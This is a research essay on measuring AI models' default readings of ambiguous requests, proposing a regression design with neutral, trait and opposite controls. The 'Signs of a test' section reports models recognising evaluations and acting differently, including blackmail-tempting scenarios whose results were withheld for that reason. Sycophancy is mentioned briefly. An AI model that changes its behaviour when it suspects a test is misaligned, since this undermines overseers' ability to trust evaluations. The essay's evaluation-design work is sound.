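A request that seems to have no context may still come with a system prompt, stored information about the user or instructions on other subjects. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of unrelated instructions. They listed 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. Each prompt stated ten of them, and the researchers checked whether the models also met the other ten.

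In 41.1% of cases, models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. But how often they met unstated requirements depended on which other requirements the prompt contained, with a standard deviation of 8.9 percentage points between prompts, more than twice the variation for stated requirements. A company's system prompt could therefore change a default without mentioning the behavior in question.

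A model's measured default can depend on the role it is given. When Khan and colleagues had models compare cover letters as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach, the role significantly changed the models' preferences on three of six cultural dimensions. Language can have a larger effect. In an earlier study by some of the *GYROval* researchers, the same model's answers in different languages often differed more than different models' answers in the same language.

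The order of information within a prompt can also affect a model's interpretation. In *Introducing RoséBench*, Kucharski gave models 100 statements about a "rose" and asked how many were about rosé wine. In one version, 10 clear statements about flowers came first, followed by 60 ambiguous ones about flowers and 30 ambiguous ones about wine. Many models answered around 30. Their estimates were very different when the same statements came in reverse order, and varied widely when the order was random. The demonstration is small, with five runs per model in its first part, but it illustrates how earlier clues can affect the way models interpret later ones.

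A system prompt or stored memories can influence a measured default. A tester can avoid this by using an interface with neither. People may not encounter the model that way, so it is worth repeating the test with the deployed system prompt and reporting both results.

### The judge's own defaults

When there are thousands of free responses, another model usually labels which reading of the request each one follows. That model may have its own default interpretation. If it interprets "improve this" as "shorten this", it might label a clearer but longer paragraph as a failure to follow the request instead of a different reading.

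In the study of gender bias, the judge put refusals, neutral answers and answers that recognized the ambiguity into one "unknown" category. Merzlyakova and colleagues warn that the judge may have used this category too readily, which would make free responses look less biased than they were. Some of Mistral's apparent improvement could therefore have come from the scoring.

Other judges have done well in human checks. Röttger and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with people's on 200 responses and found 99% agreement for one model and 100% for the other. Yang and colleagues report an average of 95.6% for their judges. But a judge with high average agreement can still undercount the rarer reading. Suppose 100 of 1,000 replies follow the rarer reading, and the judge mislabels half of them but gets everything else right. It agrees with people on 95% of the replies, but it puts the rarer reading's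 share at 5% instead of 10%.

People should check a sample of replies from each reading separately, without knowing which model wrote them. It should also help to describe the possible readings to the judge and ask which one the reply follows, so that the judge doesn't have to interpret the request itself.

### Sampling and reasoning settings

At a temperature of zero, repeated runs add little information. Didenko and colleagues ran most models 30 times on each scenario at that setting and got nearly identical answers. If they had counted every run as independent, their standard errors would have been too small by a factor of about 5.5.

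Repeated samples can mislead at higher temperatures too, because replies to the same request tend to be alike. A standard formula from survey research gives the effective number of replies as

effective number = total replies / (1 + ρ × (n − 1))

where n is the number of replies per request and ρ is the correlation between replies to the same request. With 20 replies to each of 50 requests and a correlation of 0.9, 1,000 replies are worth only about 55 independent ones. To find out whether a default extends across many requests, a tester should usually add requests, not samples. A temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical output either. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs at that setting produced 80 different responses.

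Asking a model to reason before it answers can change its preferences. In the cover-letter experiment, this significantly shifted ratings on three of the six dimensions. The effect on gender bias was modest. These experiments changed the instructions, so they are only indirect evidence about the built-in reasoning modes of newer models. Because users may have reasoning on or off, a tester should measure defaults both ways.

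### Model updates

A default can disappear when a developer updates a model. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. When a prompt didn't state a requirement, an update reduced the rate at which the model met it by more than 20% in 5.9% of cases. Drops that large were almost twice as common as when the prompt stated the requirement. For example, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that was easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for it.

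Responses to nonsense prompts have changed even more. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every developer accepted them at least half the time before the third quarter of 2025. Late that year, Claude Sonnet and then Claude Opus began to challenge more than 70% of them.

These changes make old measurements a poor guide to current models and can also distort comparisons. If a tester measures one reading in March and another in June, an update in between could look like a difference between the readings. The tester should record the exact version and date, and run all the conditions of an experiment in random order over the same few days. Some updates happen without notice, so repeating a few requests at the beginning and end helps detect them.

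### Signs of a test

Recent models often suspect that they are being tested, and may then behave differently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5 left out the full results of scenarios designed to tempt the model into blackmail or attempted murder. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic explained that the model had often said it recognised the scenarios as tests, and that it probably also recognised them when it didn't say so. Anthropic therefore didn't trust the results to represent real behaviour.

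An ordinary request such as "make this better" lacks that drama, and real users often send such requests. Models would plausibly be less suspicious of it, but none of the studies discussed here tested this. An ambiguous request can still look artificial, especially if it arrives with no file or background, or if its two meanings are too neatly balanced. A model that suspects it is being tested on ambiguity might ask a clarifying question that it wouldn't ask a real user.

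A tester can check whether suspicion of being tested produces the default by giving the model the same request both on its own and within realistic work, such as a folder of project files that doesn't favour either reading. In separate conversations, the tester can ask the model how likely each version is to be a test. If the model rates the realistic version as less likely to be a test but chooses each reading equally often in both versions, suspicion probably isn't producing the default. If the frequencies differ, the files could be the reason, so the tester would need to try several different sets. The model's ratings are also an imperfect measure of suspicion, because it may suspect a test without saying so.

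## A design for separating frequency from tuned disposition

A single experiment could test the rival explanations against each other. Researchers would give the same requests, each with two readings, to a base model, to the models tuned from it, and to control models trained with and without a trait. They would then test whether the tuned model's choices are better predicted by how common a reading already was or by whether it expresses the trait. The proposed design below combines methods that earlier studies used separately. None of the studies discussed here has run the whole test.

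Some studies come close to this design. In *More Than Just Style*, Liu and colleagues used the same pairs of replies to train some models toward a trait and others toward its opposite, then tested how the models interpreted indirect answers. But they used only one random seed, had no neutrally tuned control, and started from models that were already assistants.

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained copies of three models towards each end of six cultural dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism. The models' defaults moved to the trained end in every case, even when the original model had favoured the other end. This also happened on topics left out of the training. However, the questions described everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, not requests with two meanings.

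Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, come closest to this analysis. They measured how far 30 lines of open models gave way to a user's opinion on each of 240 moral questions, and tested how well earlier versions of a model predicted the released version's pattern. The base model predicted little of it beyond what the model's answers without pressure already showed. For Tülu 3 8B, the version saved after preference training removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, while another model tuned from the same base removed 19%. They compared existing models and trained no controls, so they couldn't isolate which part of the tuning caused the pattern. Their result also shows that individual items can move for reasons the base model doesn't explain, so the test needs many items.

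### Crossing the trait with frequency

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, developed the central idea using GPT-3 models that are long out of date. They showed a model 16 labelled texts in which two features always went together. For example, every text labelled 1 was a positive film review and every text labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the labels could stand for sentiment or for subject. They then tested the model on 1,200 texts that paired the features the other way, such as positive restaurant reviews. In their main example, GPT-3 labelled the texts by sentiment 92.4% of the time.

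Base and tuned models sometimes had opposite preferences. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the labels also matched the genre of the text. The base davinci model followed genre 87.9% of the time, and the tuned text-davinci-002 did so 28.7% of the time. The two models also had different pretraining data, so the difference may not be due to tuning alone.

For default interpretations, the two features are whether a reading expresses the trait and whether it is the more common reading. If the trait's reading were always the more common one, a model that had the trait would make the same choices as a model that followed frequency. The tester therefore makes the trait's reading the more common one in half of the requests and the less common one in the other half. Sharpening should make the model choose the trait's reading more often in the first half and less often in the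 second. A disposition makes the model choose it more often in both halves, although strong sharpening can hide this in the second.

### The requests

Suppose the trait is literalness, a tendency to do what the wording says and nothing more. Suitable requests might include these:

| Request | Literal reading | Broader reading |
|---|---|---|
| Can you suggest some changes to improve this function? | List ideas | Edit the code |
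| Check this letter for spelling mistakes. | List the mistakes | Return a corrected letter |
| Give me a title for this talk. | One title | Several to choose from |
| Is there a train to York on Sunday morning? (timetable attached) | Yes or no | The departure times |

The test needs about 60 of these requests from unrelated areas. The literal reply should be longer in half of them and shorter in the other half. Combined with the crossing, this gives four groups of 15, so a general preference for long or short replies can't be mistaken for literalness.

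To prepare the items, one group of people says what they would take each request to mean, which shows whether both readings are natural. A second group sees the two readings and says which is more literal, so the label doesn't depend on the tester's opinion. Neither group should know what the experiment is about.

The tester then treats the reading that appears more often in the base model's replies as the more common one. In a pilot, the tester samples these replies and keeps requests where the rarer reading appears in about 10% to 40% of them. The main analysis needs a fresh sample because some requests will have passed the pilot by luck, and their shares will look less lopsided the next time. If people strongly favour the reading that is rare in the base model's replies, the tester should check whether the base model interpreted the task correctly.

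Each request also needs about four paraphrases, since a single wording may have quirks, and two unambiguous versions, such as "Edit this function to improve it" and "List possible improvements, but leave the code alone", to check that the model can follow either interpretation. Si and colleagues ran this kind of check on GPT-3. When told to classify by topic, it did so 98.9% of the time, so its earlier preference for sentiment didn't come from an inability to recognise topics.

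This check needs care because training towards one reading can damage a model's ability to follow the other. The harder Dierking and colleagues trained their models, the less often the models followed instructions to take the opposing view. In most of these failures, the models could no longer identify which answer expressed that view. Dropping every request that a tuned model failed in its clear form might therefore remove the requests where tuning had the strongest effect. The tester should use only the base model and the neutral controls to choose which requests to keep, and report the other models' failures separately.

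### The models and controls

The experiment needs a base model and the version saved after each stage of tuning, because testing only the final model would not show where a default came from. These models are public for Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning set most of a model's values and that widely used preference datasets then changed them very little, though preference data could override them when the preferred and rejected responses were deliberately chosen to differ widely in values.

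Three kinds of control start from the same base model:

- Neutral controls go through the same stages with the same amount of data, but the data favours neither reading.
- Trait models learn from data that favours the trait.
- Opposite models learn from the same examples with the preferences reversed.

None of the training data should include the test requests or close variants.

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) mixed the opinions of two groups of people in 11 different proportions. Supervised fine-tuning on a balanced mixture removed a preference the model already had, but direct preference optimisation on the same mixture changed the model little. A neutral control therefore needs balanced data at every training stage.

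Each control also needs several random seeds. Guo and colleagues used five for each of their four versions of GPT-2, and preferences moved in the predicted direction in every one, while the control hardly moved. Neutral controls benefit from more seeds because even neutral tuning shifts a model's preferences. *A balloon effect* (2026) used eight neutrally tuned models to set thresholds for which differences counted. These thresholds were 2 to 16 times higher than those for models that differed only in their system prompts, because each tuned model came from its own training run.

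An outside group may have to use a lighter training method than the developer did. Itzhak and colleagues first checked that their version achieved at least 85% of the original model's improvement on a general knowledge test, which seems a sensible minimum.

The base model also needs a prompt format it can use. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) began its prompts to both base and tuned models with the same six worked examples of rules unrelated to the test. It then compared the tuned models' results in this format with their results in chat. The same approach would work here with examples of clear requests and ordinary replies. The neutral controls also help interpret the chat results, because they have learned the same chat format as the model under test.

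Each model would give 50 replies to each of four paraphrases of 60 requests, or 12,000 replies. Twenty replies to each clear version would add 2,400. The design needs 22 models: a base model, three tuning stages, eight neutral controls, five trait models and five opposite models. Together they would produce about 317,000 replies, which another model would have to label, with people checking a sample.

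### The regression

For each request, a computer randomly decides which reading to list first for the labelling model. The model under test never sees this list. The tester then calculates the log-odds of the first-listed reading over the other one, in the base and tuned models, and fits

tuned log-odds = a + γ × base log-odds + δ × T

where T is +½ if the first-listed reading expresses the trait and −½ if it doesn't.

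The intercept a captures any bias toward the first-listed reading, such as a labelling model's tendency to choose the first option. Because the order is random, the tested model's real preferences should not affect the intercept.

The slope γ measures sharpening. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) explains that multiplying the log-odds by γ is exact for complete answers. It is only approximate for readings, which combine many answers.

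The last term may represent a tuned disposition. Because T runs from −½ to +½, the term adds δ/2 to the log-odds of the trait's reading on each request. If δ is 2, the tuned model produces the trait's reading 73% of the time on a request where the base model produces it half the time.

There is some evidence that the two kinds of change can occur separately. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, trained small models further after their initial training. The choice of data changed which kind of rule the models treated as likely, while the training objective changed how sharp their predictions were. An assistant is far more complex than those models, so its changes may separate less cleanly.

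The full analysis adds a random term for each request and another for each paraphrase, so that replies to the same request don't count as independent evidence. The request term has to be random because T never changes within a request. If each request had its own fixed constant instead, δ could not be estimated.

With 60 requests and a leftover standard deviation of 1.5 between requests, the standard error of δ is 1.5 × 2/√60, or about 0.39. The experiment would then have an 80% chance of detecting a δ of about 1.1, enough to move an evenly split request to 63/37. Detecting a weaker disposition would require more requests.

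The explanations make these predictions:

| Explanation | a | γ | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus frequency | 0 | about 1 | 0 |
| Sharpening | 0 | above 1 | 0 |
| Tuned disposition | 0 | any value | above 0, and above the neutral controls |
| Order bias in the labelling | not 0 | any value | 0 |
| Preference for long or short replies | 0 | any value | opposite signs where the trait's reply is longer and where it is shorter |

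A γ below 1 would mean that tuning made the model's choices more even, or that the base measurements were noisy.

The tester can also regress each stage of tuning on the one before it. If supervised fine-tuning produces δ₁, and preference training has a slope of γ₂ and adds δ₂, then the final model has

δ = γ₂ × δ₁ + δ₂

A later stage can therefore double a disposition just by sharpening a tendency the model already has, without favouring the trait. Someone who compared only the base and final models would attribute the whole increase to a preference for the trait.

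### Why a baseline alone isn't enough

The design can't use just any 60 requests and rely on the regression to adjust for the base model. When researchers adjust for something they have measured imperfectly, part of its influence remains and can look like the effect of another variable, as Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) explain in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*. In their simulations, false positives were most common in large samples with moderate reliability, where the rate sometimes approached 100%.

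The size of the error is easy to calculate here. Let μ be the average base log-odds of the trait's reading, and let ρ be the reliability of the base measurements, the fraction of their variance that isn't noise. Even if tuning did nothing but sharpen, the regression would find

false δ = 2 × (1 − ρ) × γ × μ

If μ is 1, γ is 2 and ρ is 0.8, the false δ is 0.8. Adding requests would make this false δ look more certain without reducing it. Crossing the trait with frequency brings μ close to zero, which removes the false δ.

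### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, and it uses 8 requests instead of 60 to keep the arithmetic simple. Each count is the number of replies, out of 50, that followed the first-listed reading.

| Request | T | Base count | Tuned count | Base log-odds | Tuned log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +½ | 37 | 47 | 1.02 | 2.61 |
| 2 | +½ | 33 | 45 | 0.65 | 2.11 |
| 3 | +½ | 17 | 29 | −0.65 | 0.32 |
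| 4 | +½ | 13 | 20 | −1.02 | −0.40 |
| 5 | −½ | 40 | 36 | 1.35 | 0.92 |
| 6 | −½ | 30 | 17 | 0.40 | −0.65 |
| 7 | −½ | 20 | 7 | −0.40 | −1.76 |
| 8 | −½ | 10 | 0 | −1.35 | −4.62 |

In requests 1, 2, 7 and 8, the trait's reading is the more common one, and its average share rose from 70% to 92.5%. In the other four requests, its average share rose from 30% to 48%. Sharpening alone would have lowered the share in those four, so the raw counts already suggest a preference for the trait.

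The base log-odds average zero in both halves of the table, so δ is just the difference between the average tuned log-odds of the two halves:

δ = 1.16 − (−1.52) = 2.68

The intercept is the midpoint of the two averages, −0.18. The slope is the sum of base × tuned log-odds divided by the sum of the squared base log-odds:

γ = 12.15 / 6.89 = 1.76

The 95% confidence intervals are 1.84 to 3.53 for δ, 1.31 to 2.22 for γ, and −0.60 to 0.24 for a. The model therefore seems to combine sharpening with a preference for the trait, with no clear sign of an order bias.

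Suppose that, among the controls, the eight neutral models have δ values of −0.3, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6. Their average is 0.15 and their standard deviation 0.29, so another neutral model should fall between about −0.57 and 0.87 in 95% of cases. The tested model's whole confidence interval is well above this range. If the trait models average 4.8 and the opposite models −4.1, the test can also detect the trait in both directions.

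These results would indicate a tuned disposition of moderate strength, a little over half as strong as in models trained on that trait alone. It would move a request from an even split to about 79/21. Ranking the models by δ would give much weaker evidence, because even if the tested model were no different from the eight neutral ones, it would have the highest δ one time in nine.

### Zeros and noisy baselines

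In request 8, none of the tuned model's 50 replies followed the first-listed reading, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Dropping the request would be a mistake because it would remove the most extreme results. The usual remedy is to add ½ to both counts, which *Inference for binomial probability based on dependent Bernoulli random variables* attributes to Gart and colleagues. The table uses this correction throughout, so the last entry is log(0.5/50.5), or −4.62.

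That entry has a lot of influence. If one of the 50 replies had gone the other way, δ would have been 2.41 instead of 2.68, and γ 1.54 instead of 1.76. The adjustment also works less well when replies are correlated, as they are when the tester pools several paraphrases.

A logistic regression avoids most of this by working with the counts themselves. A reading with a 1% share will often appear 0 times out of 50, and the regression allows for this instead of treating the 0 as an exact measurement. It can still fail if nearly all the counts are 0 or 50. *To tune or not to tune* describes how estimates from sparse data become too large, unstable or impossible to calculate, and how Firth's penalty reduces the problem.

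Noise in the base measurements makes γ too small. If luck pushes a request's base log-odds up, its tuned log-odds don't rise with it, so the line through the points becomes flatter. *Reflection on modern methods* gives the standard formula:

measured slope = ρ × true slope

In the example, the base log-odds have a variance of about 1.15 within each half of the table. Sampling error accounts for about 0.10 of that, which makes ρ about 0.92 and the corrected γ about 1.9. With only 10 replies per request, ρ would have been about 0.68, so a true slope of 1.5 would have looked like 1.02 and the tester would have missed the sharpening.

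The base model may respond differently to each paraphrase, which adds noise beyond sampling error. The tester can estimate ρ by measuring base shares twice, with different paraphrases, and correlating the two sets. *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* describes more general corrections that also use repeated measurements, and notes that the simple formula fails when the noisy variable is related to another variable in the regression. The crossing helps here too, because it keeps base log-odds unrelated to T.

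### A reversal without a preference

If the trait's reading usually has fewer possible wordings, sharpening could produce a δ even though nobody favoured the trait. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) reports a closely related effect, that sharpening favours shorter answers because they have a higher total probability. Varying which reading has the longer reply therefore removes much of the risk.

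A more direct check is to sharpen the base model without tuning it. Power sampling does this by drawing complete answers with probabilities proportional to a power of their original probabilities. The tester can measure reading shares in the sharpened model and use their log-odds in the regression instead of the ordinary ones. A fall in δ to around zero would mean the wordings were responsible, while little change would mean they weren't.

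The right power isn't obvious because the slope between readings may not equal the power that applies to whole replies. The tester should try several values and report the results for each. In the worked example, a δ that appeared only when the power was exactly 1 would be poor evidence of a disposition.

### Results that would count against a tuned disposition

The tester should publish the requests, the rules for excluding them and the criteria for a verdict before testing the tuned model. Any of these results would count against a tuned disposition:

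- δ falls within the range of the neutral controls. If both are clearly above zero, tuning in general produces the shift, and nothing specific to this model's data is needed to explain it.
- The share of the trait's reading rises where that reading was already the commoner one and falls where it was the rarer one, as sharpening predicts.
- δ comes from only one area, such as coding, which would make it a narrow habit.
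- δ changes sign depending on which reading has the longer reply.
- The sharpened base model shows the same shift.

A δ close to zero is informative only if the trait and opposite models clearly differ. If they don't, the requests may not be able to reveal the trait, and the experiment has failed. The confidence interval also needs to be narrow. An interval from −0.3 to 0.4 would rule out all but a slight disposition, while one from −1.5 to 1.8 would rule out very little.

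A positive result would show that tuning moved the model towards readings that people consider literal, but not that the developer intended this.

### When there is no base model to test

The developers of most commercial assistants don't release the base model, so an outside group can't measure γ or δ as defined above. It can still use the same 60 requests and sort them into more common and rarer ones, using the human norms or the average shares from several open base models in place of the missing baseline.

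The most useful comparison is between two versions of the same assistant. If both follow the regression, the difference between them is

change in log-odds = constant + (γ_new − γ_old) × base log-odds + (δ_new − δ_old) × T

The base log-odds are unknown, but if the crossing has worked, they are unrelated to T and cancel out of the average. Suppose the average log-odds of the trait's reading rise from 0.2 to 0.9 between versions. Greater sharpening would raise the log-odds for some requests and lower them for others by about the same amount, so it can't explain a rise of 0.7 in the average. That rise implies that δ increased by 1.4.

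This calculation assumes that both versions came from the same base model. If the new version had different pretraining, that could have caused the change. A statement from the developer that only the tuning changed would make the result much stronger. So would a matching change in the developer's published rules.

Comparisons between companies are weaker evidence about tuning. If one company's assistant has a higher average than another's on the same balanced requests, the two interpret people differently. But the models also differ in their pretraining, which predicted biases better than tuning did in the cross-tuning experiment. Such a comparison can show at most that one model leans further towards the trait across both common and rare readings.

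Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model, which makes controls possible. Dierking and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini this way, towards both ends of each value. An outside group could create trait, opposite and neutral versions of an assistant and see where the original falls among them. That would show whether the requests can detect the trait and how much ordinary fine-tuning disturbs the results. It wouldn't show where the assistant's own leaning came from, because every version would start from a model the company had already tuned.
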